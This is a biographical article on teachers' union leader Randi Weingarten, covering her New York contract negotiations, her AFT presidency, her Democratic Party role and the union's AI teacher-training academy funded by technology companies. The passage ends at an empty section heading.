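# Randi Weingarten: from labor lawyer and New York union leader to president of the American Federation of Teachers

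## Labor lawyer, teacher and New York union president, 1980 to 2009

Randi Weingarten, born in 1957, is an American labor leader, lawyer and former high school teacher. She has been president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) since July 2008. The AFT is the second-largest teachers' union in the United States. According to ASU+GSV Summit's *Randi Weingarten*, its 1.8 million members include teachers, school support staff, university faculty, nurses and government employees. Weingarten led the AFT's New York City local, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), from 1998 to 2009. The UFT represents most of the city's public school teachers. Both unions belong to the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of labor unions, which represents organized labor in national politics but leaves bargaining with employers to its member unions.

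In collective bargaining, a union and an employer negotiate a contract that binds both. The contract for New York's teachers covers pay, hours, duties outside the classroom, staffing and much else about how a school is run. Their employer is the city government, so a dispute over the contract is usually also a dispute with the mayor.

New York's Taylor Law lets public employees organize and bargain, but unlike workers at private companies, they may not strike when talks fail, and the law penalizes those who do. Deadlocked talks go to a state mediator, who tries to bring the sides together, and then to a panel of outsiders.

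Weingarten saw the law applied in eleventh grade, when her mother, a teacher in Nyack, north of the city, went on strike with her colleagues. The strike lasted six weeks according to a November 2013 letter by Weingarten, published by HuffPost, and seven according to other accounts. The district could have fired the strikers. It fined her mother two days' pay for each day on strike, or about 60 days' pay for six weeks, a third of a typical school year. Later that year the school board cut $2 million from its budget. Weingarten and some other students persuaded the board to let them survey the effects, and the results led several members to reverse the cuts.

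### Training and work as the union's counsel

Weingarten earned a degree in labor relations from Cornell University in 1980, after a year as an assistant to the labor committee of the New York State Senate. She earned a law degree from Yeshiva University's Cardozo School of Law in 1983. She wrote in the 2013 letter that she had looked for work at a firm representing unions, but that such firms wanted experienced lawyers. She instead joined the Manhattan firm Stroock & Stroock & Lavan, where she handled several bitter cases for the UFT in arbitration, a process in which an outside arbitrator hears both sides of a dispute and decides it.

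In 1986 she left the firm to become counsel to Sandra Feldman, the UFT's new president. She handled important grievances (formal complaints that the employer has broken the contract) and lawsuits against the city and state over school funding and safety. By the early 1990s she was also the union's main contract negotiator.

An early case led Weingarten to Clara Barton High School in Brooklyn, where she later taught. In 1987 teachers returned to the school after a renovation and found it full of debris and asbestos-contaminated dust. A court closed the school for two months, and Weingarten negotiated the rules for finishing the work safely. Leo Casey, a social studies teacher there, described the episode in a statement published on the education historian Diane Ravitch's blog (Ravitch (2013), in *Leo Casey Defends Randi Weingarten Against Critics*). According to Casey, those rules became the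 basis for later school construction across the city. Weingarten told him at the time that she wanted to teach in a city high school, partly because it would make her a better advocate for teachers.

### How much Weingarten taught

She taught at Clara Barton from the fall of 1991 until June 1997. Her courses were American history and government, law, and ethical issues in medicine, which the school offered to its nursing students. She and Casey also taught Advanced Placement political science, a college-level course, and coached the school's team for We the People, a national civics competition in which students debate constitutional questions. In 1995 the team won the New York State championship and came fourth in the country.

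Official biographies, such as the Albert Shanker Institute's *Randi Weingarten*, say she was a history teacher from 1991 to 1997 but don't say how much she taught. This has annoyed critics for years, because she was the union's counsel and chief negotiator throughout. Weingarten gave the most exact account herself, in the 2013 letter answering Mercedes Schneider, a Louisiana teacher and AFT member. She wrote that she taught a full load of five periods for one semester, and one, two or three courses at a time for the other five and a half years. If five courses make a full load, as Schneider had worked out from the city's contracts, this amounts to between about one and a half and just under four years of full-time teaching.

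Her opponents give similar figures. In 1998 a rival for the UFT presidency reported knowing of only five months of full-time work, about a semester, in 1992, followed by perhaps one class a day. The remark appears in RedState's *AFT President Could Receive Over $200k in Teacher Pension Benefits* (2023), by an analyst at the Freedom Foundation, which campaigns against public-sector unions. The foundation had obtained Weingarten's personnel file and read it as showing at most three full-time years, because the city listed her as "regularly appointed" after an initial period as a substitute. Reason's *Randi Weingarten Only Taught for 3 Years* repeated the three years as fact. That is more full-time teaching than Weingarten herself claims. "Regularly appointed" probably describes a type of employment rather than the number of classes she taught, and the RedState article concedes that its meaning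 is unclear.

The foundation's main complaint was about Weingarten's pension. It found that the city had credited her with more than 15 years of service, most of it for time on leave as a union officer. She told the New York Post that the foundation's calculation was "completely wrong".

The journalist Wayne Barrett made a harsher charge in the Village Voice in May 2003. According to InfluenceWatch's *Randi Weingarten*, a profile hostile to her, he reported that outside her one full-time semester she had been a day-to-day substitute who taught about one day in four. Casey called this false and accused the city's education department of giving Barrett the records in revenge for the union's opposition to its school reforms. He also reproduced an open letter from 22 former students, colleagues and supervisors, who wrote that Weingarten taught regular classes and was there virtually every day.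 Weingarten's explanation was that the city coded teachers as "per diem" staff if they entered, as she had, by an alternative route to certification.

The signatories had seen her teach, so their letter carries considerable weight, though Casey was also a close friend and by then ran an AFT-affiliated institute. The letter is evidence of her attendance, not of how many courses she taught. There is little dispute that she taught full-time for one semester and part-time for the rest, while also holding a demanding job at the union.

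### Succeeding Feldman

UFT members elected Weingarten assistant secretary in 1995 and treasurer in 1997, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Randi Weingarten*. Albert Shanker, the AFT's long-serving president, died in February 1997. Feldman took over the national union that May while keeping her New York post, and Weingarten gave up teaching to become Feldman's executive assistant.

Feldman could not do both jobs for long, and in February 1998 the UFT's executive council chose Weingarten to replace her (Archer, 1998, *Union Makes Offer That Befuddles N.Y.C. Officials*). The union's constitution required an election within a year of the appointment, and in 1999 she won 74 percent of the vote against two opponents. She won again in 2001, in 2004 with more than 88 percent, and in 2007 with 87 percent. These margins partly reflect her popularity, but one caucus, Unity, has held nearly every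 leadership post in the UFT since the 1960s, so the council's choice in 1998 probably mattered more than any of the later votes.

Her first large initiative as president was an offer to help turn around Public School 63, a struggling elementary school in the Bronx. The ten-point plan of May 1998 included smaller classes, research-based reading programs, and a longer school day and year, with extra pay for the extra time. The plan puzzled city officials. Judith Rizzo, a deputy chancellor, told Archer that nine of the ten points were already on the school system's agenda, and asked what the union was bringing. Weingarten answered that it could bring changes to the contract. Her first contract as president also centered on trading more working time for more money.

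### The contracts of 2002, 2005 and 2006

In 2000, the union argued that the city paid too little to keep its teachers. Callaci writes in *The Weingarten years*, a history that the UFT published in 2010, that city teachers earned 25 percent less than their suburban colleagues when Weingarten took over. In an interview carried by JTA early in her presidency, Weingarten said that a teacher shortage had forced the city to hire more than 10,000 teachers without state certification or advanced degrees, and that over 17,000 of the most experienced teachers could already retire.

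Talks with Mayor Rudolph Giuliani's administration opened in September 2000, and the old contract expired in November without a new one. Weingarten wanted a 22 percent raise, and Giuliani offered 8 percent. They also fought over school vouchers, public money for private school tuition, which Giuliani favored and the union opposed. A state mediator joined the talks in the spring of 2001 but made no progress, and in June Weingarten asked for arbitration. She also tried to influence who would succeed Giuliani. The UFT backed Alan Hevesi in the Democratic primary for mayor and then Fernando Ferrer in the runoff. Both lost, and Michael Bloomberg, then a Republican, won the general election.

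Talks with the new administration collapsed in March 2002, and Weingarten began preparing the union for its first strike since the 1970s. A strike would have been illegal under the Taylor Law and expensive for every teacher who took part. In April the state panel recommended a large raise and a longer working week, which gave each side something it could defend. In June the two sides agreed to raise pay by 16 to 22 percent in exchange for 100 more minutes of work a week. The union had asked for 22 percent.

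The next contract negotiations were about control as much as money. The contract expired in May 2003, when Bloomberg and his schools chancellor, Joel Klein, were already reorganizing the school system. In January 2004 Klein proposed merit pay, which ties a teacher's earnings to performance. In February Bloomberg proposed replacing the union's 200-page contract with eight pages of guidelines. The union wanted raises and smaller classes, and was determined to keep its contract rules. Weingarten rejected both proposals and asked for a mediator, but by May she had agreed to discuss merit pay.

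During the next year, the union advertised on television and in the subway, and on June 1, 2005, nearly 20,000 teachers filled Madison Square Garden, where Weingarten called for a strike vote and again asked for state arbitration. The two sides resumed talks in August and reached a deal on October 3. Pay rose 14.25 percent over 52 months, backdated to June 2003, or about 3.1 percent a year. In return, teachers accepted a slightly longer day, with the added time going to tutoring, and the union gave up its control over some staffing decisions.

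Only 63 percent voted to ratify. For a president who had won re-election with 88 percent the year before, this was a real protest.

The city and the union negotiated the third contract quickly, without a mediator or a strike threat. On November 6, 2006, nearly a year before the existing contract ran out, they agreed on a raise of 7.1 percent over two years. The annual raise was slightly larger than in 2005, and the city asked for no extra working time or other concessions in exchange, although it had demanded them from other unions. Base pay for the most senior teachers passed $100,000, which brought city salaries into line with those in the suburbs for the first time. Observers at the time thought Bloomberg wanted the UFT on his side in a coming fight over school funding with Eliot Spitzer, the incoming governor. If they were right, the union's political influence helped its members more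 in 2006 than two years of rallies and advertisements had before.

The city negotiated health benefits separately, with the Municipal Labor Committee, an umbrella group of more than 100 public-sector unions. Weingarten chaired the committee for ten years.

The three raises compound to between 42 and 49 percent, consistent with the 43 percent that the UFT and the press both cite for her record on pay. That figure is not adjusted for inflation or for the longer hours in the first two contracts.

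### Bonuses and child care providers

Merit pay became an issue again in 2007. Weingarten had argued that paying teachers individually for results would set them against each other. In October she agreed to a voluntary program that gave bonuses to schools that met their targets for student improvement. A committee at each school divided the money among the union's members. The same day, the city agreed to support a pension change the union wanted, which would let teachers with 25 years of service retire at 55.

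Callaci presents the bonus plan as an example of Weingarten's skill in turning a divisive idea into a reward for collaboration. InfluenceWatch cites two critics of the plan: Andrew Wolf, a columnist for the New York Sun, who called it "socialism for schools", and the Stanford political scientist Terry Moe, who argued that Weingarten had resisted merit pay until Bloomberg paid heavily for a diluted version of it. These accounts are compatible, because Bloomberg got bonuses linked to student results, which unions had long opposed, and Weingarten made sure that no individual teacher's pay depended on a principal's judgment or a single class's scores.

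The union also grew outside the schools. Between 2005 and 2007, when it had 113,000 active and 56,000 retired members, it organized 28,000 child care providers who worked from their own homes. It was the largest successful union drive in the city since the UFT was founded in 1960.

### The quarrel with Klein

Weingarten liked to tell the story of her first lunch with Klein, in 2002. He asked how the schools should change, and she answered, "Sustainable and incremental change." Klein winced and said the reform had to be radical. Medina (2008) reported in *A Schools Veteran Girds for a Broader Battlefield*, a New York Times profile, that Klein confirmed the substance of the exchange through a spokesman. Klein also called the union part of a system that had put "the needs of adults ahead of the needs of kids".

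In 2009 Klein told the journalist Steven Brill that fixed pay scales, seniority and tenure were all wrong for children. Tenure means that a school system can dismiss a teacher only for cause and after a formal process; seniority rules protect those who have served longest, most importantly in layoffs. Critics argue that a principal who cannot choose, reward or remove teachers by how well they teach can do little to improve a school, and that the pupils with the weakest teachers suffer for it. Eva Moskowitz, who had chaired the City Council's education committee, complained to Medina that the contract regulated everything from classroom hours to staff meetings and exempted teachers from lunchroom duty, which made it "extremely difficult to deliver high-quality education".

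In reply, Weingarten has argued that tenure is a right to due process, not a job for life. In 2011 she said that layoffs by seniority were imperfect but "the best mechanism we have", because without them managers could favor their friends or get rid of people for being expensive. Experienced teachers do cost more, so a principal with a tight budget has a reason to let them go that is unrelated to their teaching. This is a good argument against unchecked discretion but a weaker one for using length of service alone, since a fair evaluation system might guard against the same abuses.

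She also objected to the portrayal of the UFT as a union that blocked everything. She told Medina that she judged any proposal by asking, "Is it fair for members, and is it good for kids?" The union had opened two charter schools (publicly funded schools run outside the regular system), accepted the bonus plan and given up some control over staffing in 2005. But it held firm on tenure. Weingarten objected fiercely when the city considered using test scores in tenure decisions, and in 2008 legislators introduced bills in both houses of the state legislature to forbid it. She denied having asked for them.

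Rod Paige, a former US education secretary who considered teachers' unions the biggest obstacle to school reform, told Medina that he would have sided with Klein in probably every argument, but that he found "a sense of reasonableness" in Weingarten. But in July 2009, as she prepared to leave, the Wall Street Journal's editorial page accused her and the UFT of blocking innovation in the city's schools, according to Aarons (2009) in *Weingarten an “Enemy of Education?”*.

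Weingarten won the AFT presidency in 2008 and held it alongside the UFT presidency for a year, as Shanker and Feldman had done before her. One of her last agreements with the city, in June 2009, reduced some pension benefits for new teachers but kept retirement at 55 and restored the traditional start of the teachers' year after Labor Day. She stepped down from the UFT on July 31, 2009, about eleven and a half years after the executive council had chosen her, and Michael Mulgrew took over. Biographies often get the date of her departure wrong or leave it vague. They give her ten years at the head of the UFT (Penguin Random House's *Randi Weingarten*), eleven (ASU+GSV Summit) or twelve (Albert Shanker Institute), and some have the job ending in 2008.

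## National union president, AFL-CIO leader and Democratic Party figure, 2008 to 2026

Edward McElroy, who had led the AFT since 2004, announced in February 2008 that he would retire at the union's convention that summer. On July 14, delegates meeting in Chicago elected Weingarten, who ran unopposed, to succeed him. Antonia Cortese and Lorretta Johnson won the other two top posts. *New AFT Leader Vows to Bring Down NCLB Law* (Honawar, 2008) reports that this made the AFT the first major union led by three women. Weingarten was also the first openly gay person elected president of a national American union.

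In her acceptance speech, *The union is the solution*, Weingarten (2008) credited Shanker with seeing that the movement for school improvement would "roll right over" a union that did not lead it. Her approach in her first years in office largely fit this view. Politicians in both parties wanted merit pay and easier dismissal of weak teachers, and she usually bargained over the terms instead of refusing outright.

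### How the presidency works

AFT members elect their president indirectly. Under the AFT's *Constitution and Bylaws* (2024), each local union's members elect delegates by secret ballot, and the delegates meet at a convention in even-numbered years to elect the officers for two-year terms. The president, secretary-treasurer, executive vice president and 43 vice presidents make up the executive council, which governs the union between conventions and sets the president's salary. The president runs the staff and carries out the policies of the convention and the council. Local unions bargain their own contracts, so a national president can help shape a deal in Washington or Newark but needs the local's agreement.

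Weingarten has won by very large majorities. In 2014 she took 97.6 percent of the vote among about 2,800 delegates, despite talk of a revolt by opposition factions, notably in Chicago. *Weingarten Wins Re-election to AFT Presidency by Wide Margin* (Sawchuk, 2014) described the result as expected. Candidates run on party slates, and all of the more than 40 vice presidents elected that year belonged to hers. As with Unity in New York, one organized group dominates the union's internal politics. Convention votes are therefore weaker evidence of ordinary members' views than a contract ratification, in which every covered teacher can vote.

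On July 18, 2026, delegates in Washington gave Weingarten a tenth term. Unlike the larger National Education Association (NEA), the AFT has no term limits for its officers (Sparks, 2026, *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*). Only Shanker, president from 1974 to 1997, has served longer. Weingarten would have to win again in 2028 and 2030 to pass him.

The union had 1.4 million members when she took over. The AFT (2026) reported 1.875 million at the July convention, an increase of about a third. It grew despite the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Janus v. AFSCME*, which stopped public-sector unions from charging fees to nonmembers they represented. Teachers account for only part of the growth. Weingarten told the 2026 convention that the union had gained nearly 60,000 members in 179 new bargaining groups over the previous year, and Sparks reported that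 most of those groups were in health care.

Most of the new school groups were at charter schools, nearly 20 campuses in all. Organizing charter teachers gives the union a stake in schools whose expansion it often opposes. Weingarten has long said that charters can be useful places to test ideas but should not replace neighborhood schools. In March 2013, police in Philadelphia arrested her and 18 others at a protest against school closures.

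### Evaluating and dismissing teachers

At the 2008 convention, delegates passed a resolution urging local unions to consider peer review, in which experienced teachers mentor and evaluate their colleagues. The AFT's Toledo, Ohio, local had pioneered the practice 27 years earlier, but few others had copied it. A delegate from Pittsburgh objected that solidarity would suffer if some teachers could judge whether others were qualified. Weingarten admitted to Honawar that the idea was "scary" for those who had not tried it. She argued that principals were already removing members, and that teachers would do better to help their colleagues and take some control of the process.

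She soon faced a harder version of the problem in Washington, where the schools chancellor, Michelle Rhee, wanted much more freedom to remove teachers. Their agreement allowed the city, after a one-year period, to dismiss teachers it rated ineffective. The two sides settled in April 2010, and the local's members ratified the contract that June. Some accounts misdate the agreement to 2008, when Rhee was making her early proposals.

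The same local postponed its May 2010 election for officers because of a procedural dispute. In August Weingarten ordered its president, George Parker, to hold the vote by mid-September or let the AFT run it. Parker replied that she had no authority to interfere, but the AFT eventually took over the election.

In February 2011 Weingarten proposed a national plan for dismissing tenured teachers. A school district would first have to evaluate teachers by several measures, including how much their students improved on tests. A tenured teacher rated unsatisfactory would then have a year to improve, with help. If the teacher did not improve, the district could complete the dismissal within 100 days. The whole process would take about 15 months.

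The plan was a considerable concession on test scores, since she had fought their use in New York's tenure decisions only three years earlier. It was also a defense of tenure. Districts were expecting layoffs, and mayors including Bloomberg and Newark's Cory Booker were attacking seniority rules. A workable way to remove bad teachers would weaken the case for abolishing everyone's protections. But the plan depended on good evaluations, and a district with a poor evaluation system could use the faster process to dismiss the wrong teachers.

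Weingarten continued to defend tenure itself. In 2014 a California judge ruled that the state's tenure protections were unconstitutional, a decision that a higher court reversed in 2016. Arne Duncan, President Obama's education secretary, sided with the judge, and Weingarten accused him of adding "to the polarization" of the debate. In a 2014 letter to Time magazine, she argued that the states with the best academic results also had the strongest due process rights for teachers. That is weak evidence that tenure helps students, since states also differ in wealth, school spending and many other ways. Her other argument seems stronger insofar as it concerns recruitment, because poor schools need experienced teachers, who have less reason to stay where they have little support and cannot safely complain.

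### Merit pay in Newark

In October 2012, Weingarten negotiated a teachers' contract for Newark, New Jersey, with the state's Republican governor, Chris Christie. The contract accepted merit pay for individual teachers, going further than New York's 2007 bonus plan, which had rewarded whole schools. In return, teachers got a role in evaluating one another's performance, which was rare at the time. The New York Times called the contract a "landmark compromise".

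Weingarten had criticized "merit pay schemes" and continued to do so. The positions are easier to reconcile if she objected mainly to who decided on the bonuses. A bonus based on a principal's opinion or a formula gives management more power over teachers, but basing it partly on other teachers' judgment gives some of that power to the profession. She made the same argument for peer review in 2008. Supporters of merit pay in New York hoped that the UFT would follow the Newark example.

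### Testing and the Every Student Succeeds Act

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in 2002, held schools accountable for their students' results on annual tests. In her first speech as AFT president, Weingarten called it "too badly broken to be fixed". She has said that tests are useful for showing which students need help, and that she accepts them as one measure among several of how students and teachers are doing. She objects to high-stakes tests, which penalize schools or teachers for low scores and so give them a reason to neglect whatever is not tested.

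With the AFT's support, Congress replaced the No Child Left Behind Act in 2015 with the Every Student Succeeds Act. States no longer had to use test scores to evaluate teachers to meet federal requirements, and they could consider other factors when judging schools. The act also limited the education secretary's influence over teacher evaluation and kept Title I, the federal funding for schools with many poor students. Weingarten said it had consigned "test-and-punish strategies to the trash heap".

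Weingarten won on teacher evaluation, but states must still test students in reading and math every year from third to eighth grade and once in high school. Alyson Klein (2024), in *AFT's Randi Weingarten on Kamala Harris*, attributed this to pressure from civil rights organizations and their allies in Congress, who often side with the union on other issues. Advocates of annual testing value it because comparable scores show where schools are failing poor and minority students. Weingarten was still fighting the tests at the 2024 convention, sixteen years after her first speech. She said it was "well past time" to stop basing federal education law on high-stakes tests, and that projects, portfolios and presentations show more of what students can do. They probably do, but they are much harder to compare across schools.

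### The dispute over reopening schools

In April 2020, after the COVID-19 pandemic closed most American schools, the AFT published a five-stage plan for reopening them. That summer the Trump administration pressed schools to open. Weingarten opposed the push and threatened "safety strikes" where conditions were unsafe.

The best-documented part of the controversy concerns the guidance on reopening that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued in February 2021. The Republican-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic later obtained records showing that the AFT had received a draft before publication and sent back edits. Two of its suggestions appeared almost word for word in the final text. One concerned alternative work arrangements for staff who were at high risk from the virus or lived with someone who was. The other noted that a new variant might require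 updating the guidance.

CDC officials testified that it was "uncommon" for the agency to seek and use line-by-line edits from outside organizations. CDC director Rochelle Walensky said the guidance was "free from political meddling" and the agency had consulted more than 50 organizations. These statements do not really conflict, because agencies normally consult widely but adopt wording from few of the organizations they consult.

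The records are good evidence that the AFT had unusual access and some influence on the text, but much weaker evidence that it kept schools closed. The guidance was advisory and came out about eleven months after the first closures, and states and school districts made the decisions. The union's resistance in the summer of 2020 probably mattered more than its edits, as did the positions of its locals, which negotiated with districts over when and how teachers would return.

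In testimony to the subcommittee on April 26, 2023, Weingarten denied that the AFT had exercised undue influence and said that it had worked to reopen schools "every day from February on". Lori Lightfoot, the outgoing mayor of Chicago, whose teachers belong to an AFT local, said on CNN that this was "not the reality that was happening on the ground". Lightfoot was a Democrat, so her complaint is harder to dismiss as partisan, but she also had her own disputes with the local to defend.

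Weingarten changed her position on whether school closures had harmed students. In February 2021 she told Axios that "kids are resilient and kids will recover". In 2022 scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test of a sample of students, fell by the most in decades. The next year she told the New York Times Magazine that "all of us were wrong" to have denied learning loss. She admitted a mistake about the effects of closures, which she attributed to others as well as herself, but did not concede that the union had been wrong to resist reopening.

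### Office in the AFL-CIO

Three weeks after Weingarten became AFT president, the AFL-CIO's Executive Council elected her as a vice president to the seat McElroy had vacated. People's World gives the date as August 5. The council consists of the federation's two top officers and 55 vice presidents, according to the AFL-CIO.

The AFL-CIO (2017) explained in a constitutional amendment that its vice presidents are elected and serve as individuals, although almost all are officers of their own unions at the time. Ballotpedia describes Weingarten's seat as an AFL-CIO vice president as a consequence of leading the AFT, which is nearly right in practice. The AFT's constitution does, however, automatically make its president a delegate to AFL-CIO conventions.

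The council guides the federation's work and can fill a vacancy in the presidency. In August 2021, after Richard Trumka's sudden death, it chose Liz Shuler as president, according to the Aspen Institute's *Liz Shuler*. Weingarten had endorsed Shuler in a statement in which the AFT called itself the federation's largest member. The AFT remained the largest until the Service Employees International Union rejoined in 2025.

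An AFL-CIO vice president has one of 57 votes and no authority over other unions' contracts or strikes. Weingarten's influence there therefore comes more from the AFT's size than from her title. In June 2026 the AFL-CIO represented nearly 15 million workers, according to The Stand's *Shuler and Redmond reelected to lead AFL-CIO* (2026), and about one in eight of them belonged to the AFT. The AFL-CIO can also make agreements in its own name, such as its 2023 partnership with Microsoft on AI.

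### The Democratic Party

Weingarten joined the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's governing body, in 2002 and stayed for 23 years. She was an important early supporter of Howard Dean's bid to chair the committee. She did not always side with Democrats in those days. In 2002 the UFT endorsed New York's Republican governor, George Pataki, for re-election.

As a DNC member, Weingarten was a superdelegate, a party figure who could vote at the presidential nominating convention without being bound by a primary result. In 2008 she pledged her vote to Hillary Clinton, who was also the AFT's first choice. After Clinton withdrew, the union endorsed Barack Obama the day before it elected Weingarten president. Obama told the AFT's convention by satellite that he favored performance pay and charter schools, and many of the union's members disagreed with him on both. Duncan's later stand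 on tenure confirmed that the disagreement was real.

The AFT endorsed Clinton again in July 2015, more than six months before the first primary contests. Some members complained that the decision was premature and ignored support for Bernie Sanders among the rank and file. In an email that WikiLeaks later published, Weingarten wrote of wanting to "go after" National Nurses United, a union that had endorsed Sanders. An early endorsement gives a union more influence with a candidate, but a union president who is also a party insider and the candidate's longtime friend can't easily persuade dissenting members that the choice was theirs.

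In January 2009 the press mentioned Weingarten as a possible appointee to the Senate seat Hillary Clinton had vacated, and in 2016 there were rumors that Clinton would make her education secretary. Her name came up for that job again after Joe Biden won the 2020 election, but he chose Miguel Cardona. That December she served as one of New York's presidential electors, who formally cast the state's votes for president.

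In the summer of 2024 she defended Biden's decision to stay in the race after his poor debate against Donald Trump. When Biden withdrew on July 21, the AFT's executive council met within hours and endorsed Vice President Kamala Harris, making the AFT the first union to do so, as Education Week (2024) reported. Weingarten called the decision a "no-brainer". Delegates already in Houston for the union's convention ratified the endorsement the next day.

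Weingarten resigned from the DNC in June 2025. In a letter to its new chair, Ken Martin, she wrote that she appeared to be "out of step with the leadership" and that she did not want to keep asking why the party was not trying to reach more people. She had supported Ben Wikler, Martin's main rival for the chair, and Martin had since left her off the committee that writes the party's nominating rules, on which she had sat for years. Her stated reason may well have been sincere, but she had also lost much of her influence inside the DNC by then.

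Weingarten remained active in Democratic politics. On October 26, 2026, she campaigned in McAllen, Texas, with Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship the following week. In her AFT column on the midterm elections, *Americans voted for pathways to a better life* (2026), she wrote that voters had rejected defunding public schools.

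## AI enters the union's agenda, 2023 to 2025

On September 13, 2023, Weingarten attended the AI Insight Forum, a meeting that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had called so that senators could hear from technology executives, labor leaders and others about AI. In a statement the AFT released that day, she wrote that AI held promise for the country but also raised "serious concerns for democracy and humankind". She called for regulation, arguing that safety rules had helped the airline industry grow. She also warned against repeating the failure to act on social media after its harm to children's mental health had become clear. In the release, the union urged Congress to act instead of leaving oversight to the companies that had created AI, but it did not name a bill, agency or particular rule.

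Weingarten was a little more specific in *AI is a) powerful, b) perilous or c) both* (2023), an AFT column dated October 15. She asked governments, without singling out Congress, for rules protecting privacy, security and well-being, and said developers should answer for any real-world harm. She also wanted new spending and training for teachers. Her listed worries included the "warnings from scientists and experts about the risk of human extinction from AI", but she proposed nothing aimed at that risk in particular.

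On June 1, 2023, the AFT's executive council adopted a resolution, *Social Media, Artificial Intelligence and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, that quoted a statement by AI company chiefs and scientists: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The council's own demands were about more immediate problems, such as privacy, misinformation and unequal access.

At the same meeting, Weingarten called generative AI, which produces text or images on request, a "complete game changer", according to the AFT's *AI resolution aims to help build ‘guardrails’*. She said school districts that tried to ban ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released in November 2022, would fail. "It will not go away," she told the council. She wanted national rules for the technology and wanted schools to treat it as a new tool.

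### The labor route to Microsoft

Weingarten first met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in 2023 to discuss a partnership, according to the Associated Press report *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025). In remarks from September 2026, transcribed in Grabien's *Randi Weingarten Details Agreement with Microsoft*, she said the approach grew out of Microsoft's long relationship with the AFL-CIO. She recalled that the message to Smith was that "AI is about to control us" and that teachers needed to be in control in their classrooms.

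The AFL-CIO and Microsoft announced a partnership on December 11, 2023. According to Microsoft's *New AI alliance will educate workers, incorporate labor’s voice in tech development* (2023), the company would teach labor leaders and workers about AI, starting that winter, and host meetings where they could give feedback directly to its developers. Microsoft also agreed to a neutrality framework for future organizing by AFL-CIO unions. A neutral employer does not campaign against a union when its workers try to form one.

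The AFL-CIO agreed to develop training materials with Microsoft and to join it in supporting apprenticeships and funding for career and technical education. Both sides promised to respect employees' right to organize and negotiate contracts. The AFT's small role at this stage was to explore joint career education projects with Microsoft.

Neutrality was labor's most concrete gain, since Microsoft could listen to workers' feedback and then ignore it. The AFL-CIO gave up little in return, though Microsoft presumably valued having a labor ally while Congress considered AI legislation.

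Weingarten gave a blunter account of her reasons at a conference of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA in January 2024. Her remarks appear in *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a critical timeline on a blog about campus labor. She said technology companies had tried and failed to replace teachers some 20 years earlier, then found that they had to work with educators to make money. She argued that unions could work with people they disliked, and that generative AI made this more urgent. If people did not master the tools and have a voice in them, she said, "human beings will not run the world, but machines will".

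### The guardrails and the 2024 resolution

In June 2024 the AFT published its "Commonsense Guardrails", the work of a committee of 67 members. The document had six principles:

- Safety and privacy come before any educational use of technology.
- Students learn mainly through contact with other people.
- Educators decide whether, when and how to use technology.
- Technology should narrow inequalities between students.
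- Schools should use it to strengthen democracy, and guard against misinformation.
- Students should learn to use it responsibly and in moderation.

In the next edition, the AFT's *Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools* (2025), the committee added responsible innovation by students, shared responsibility among everyone involved, and environmental sustainability. The practical advice is more detailed. For example, a district's technology staff should review a product before students use it, the teachers who will use a tool should choose it, and schools should avoid depending too much on one provider. This guidance binds a district only if the district adopts it as policy or agrees to it in a contract, so the new edition includes a section on bargaining.

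Delegates had addressed bargaining at the July 2024 convention in Houston, where they passed 44 resolutions, including one on AI, according to Stanford (2024), in *AFT's Assembly Featured Kamala Harris, Debates on the Israel-Hamas War, and More*. In the AI resolution, *Artificial Intelligence*, they called for "a union seat at the table" in making AI policy. They also asserted that AI's impact in the workplace is a mandatory subject of bargaining, meaning that employers must negotiate over it if the union asks. Under the resolution, the AFT would write contract language for its locals, including measures to limit job losses.

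The resolution gave locals a common position to argue from, but it could not make a subject mandatory in bargaining. Labor boards and courts decide that, and some states do not let teachers bargain at all. The resolution left out the extinction warning of 2023. It committed the AFT to work with technology developers on standards but did not mention that the union might accept money from them.

### Founding the National Academy for AI Instruction

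"We went to them — they didn't come to us," Weingarten told Gecker about the companies that fund the union's largest AI project. After approaching Microsoft, she went to OpenAI because she wanted training sessions to be able to use any company's tools. She met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2024, and that December the union and OpenAI began a joint series of classes for educators.

The AFT gave two accounts of the academy's origin in its launch announcement. Weingarten traced the idea to the AFL-CIO's partnership with Microsoft, which had led to summer symposiums for teachers. The first, in August 2024, drew 200 educators and school staff, but she said the symposiums "never reached critical mass". The union also wrote that Roy Bahat, an AFT member who runs the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta and was to join the academy's board, had first proposed it. The union probably got its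 relationship with Microsoft from the partnership and the idea of a permanent institution from Bahat.

Weingarten, Altman and Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, signed an agreement on June 10, 2025, and the unions announced the academy on July 8. They planned to base it in Manhattan, offer free workshops and online courses, and open more centers around the country by 2030.

The $23 million budget covers five years. Microsoft pledged $12.5 million. OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) puts that company's share at $10 million, with $8 million in cash and $2 million in engineering help, computing access and technical advice. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, offered $500,000, which an AFT spokesman described as a first-year contribution, according to CBS News. The cash pledges therefore came to $21 million, well over half of it from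 Microsoft.

### Who controls the training

Gecker reported that educators design and lead the courses and that the unions own the materials. On July 22, two weeks after the public launch and six weeks after Weingarten had signed with Altman, the AFT's executive council adopted the resolution *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*. The resolution endorsed the academy as an "AFT-led initiative" and promised educators "robust representation" on the academy's decision-making bodies, but did not say how many seats they would have.

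Reports from the classes mostly fit these terms. At a workshop in San Antonio in September 2025, about 50 teachers tried ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini, whose maker, Google, was not one of the academy's funders. The Associated Press, however, captioned its photograph of the workshop "a Microsoft AI skilling event". On March 18, 2026, about 50 teachers met in New York to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. One science teacher wanted an agent that would check his lessons for gaps and confusing wording. Teachers train other teachers at the academy "with limited support from developers", according to *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026).

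John Holleran, an academy instructor, went further at a panel in June 2026. He said the companies had no part in developing course content, though their representatives sometimes visited to collect feedback and answer questions, according to the AFT's *In the AI revolution, who gets to lead the nation's classrooms?* (2026).

### Progress toward 400,000 teachers

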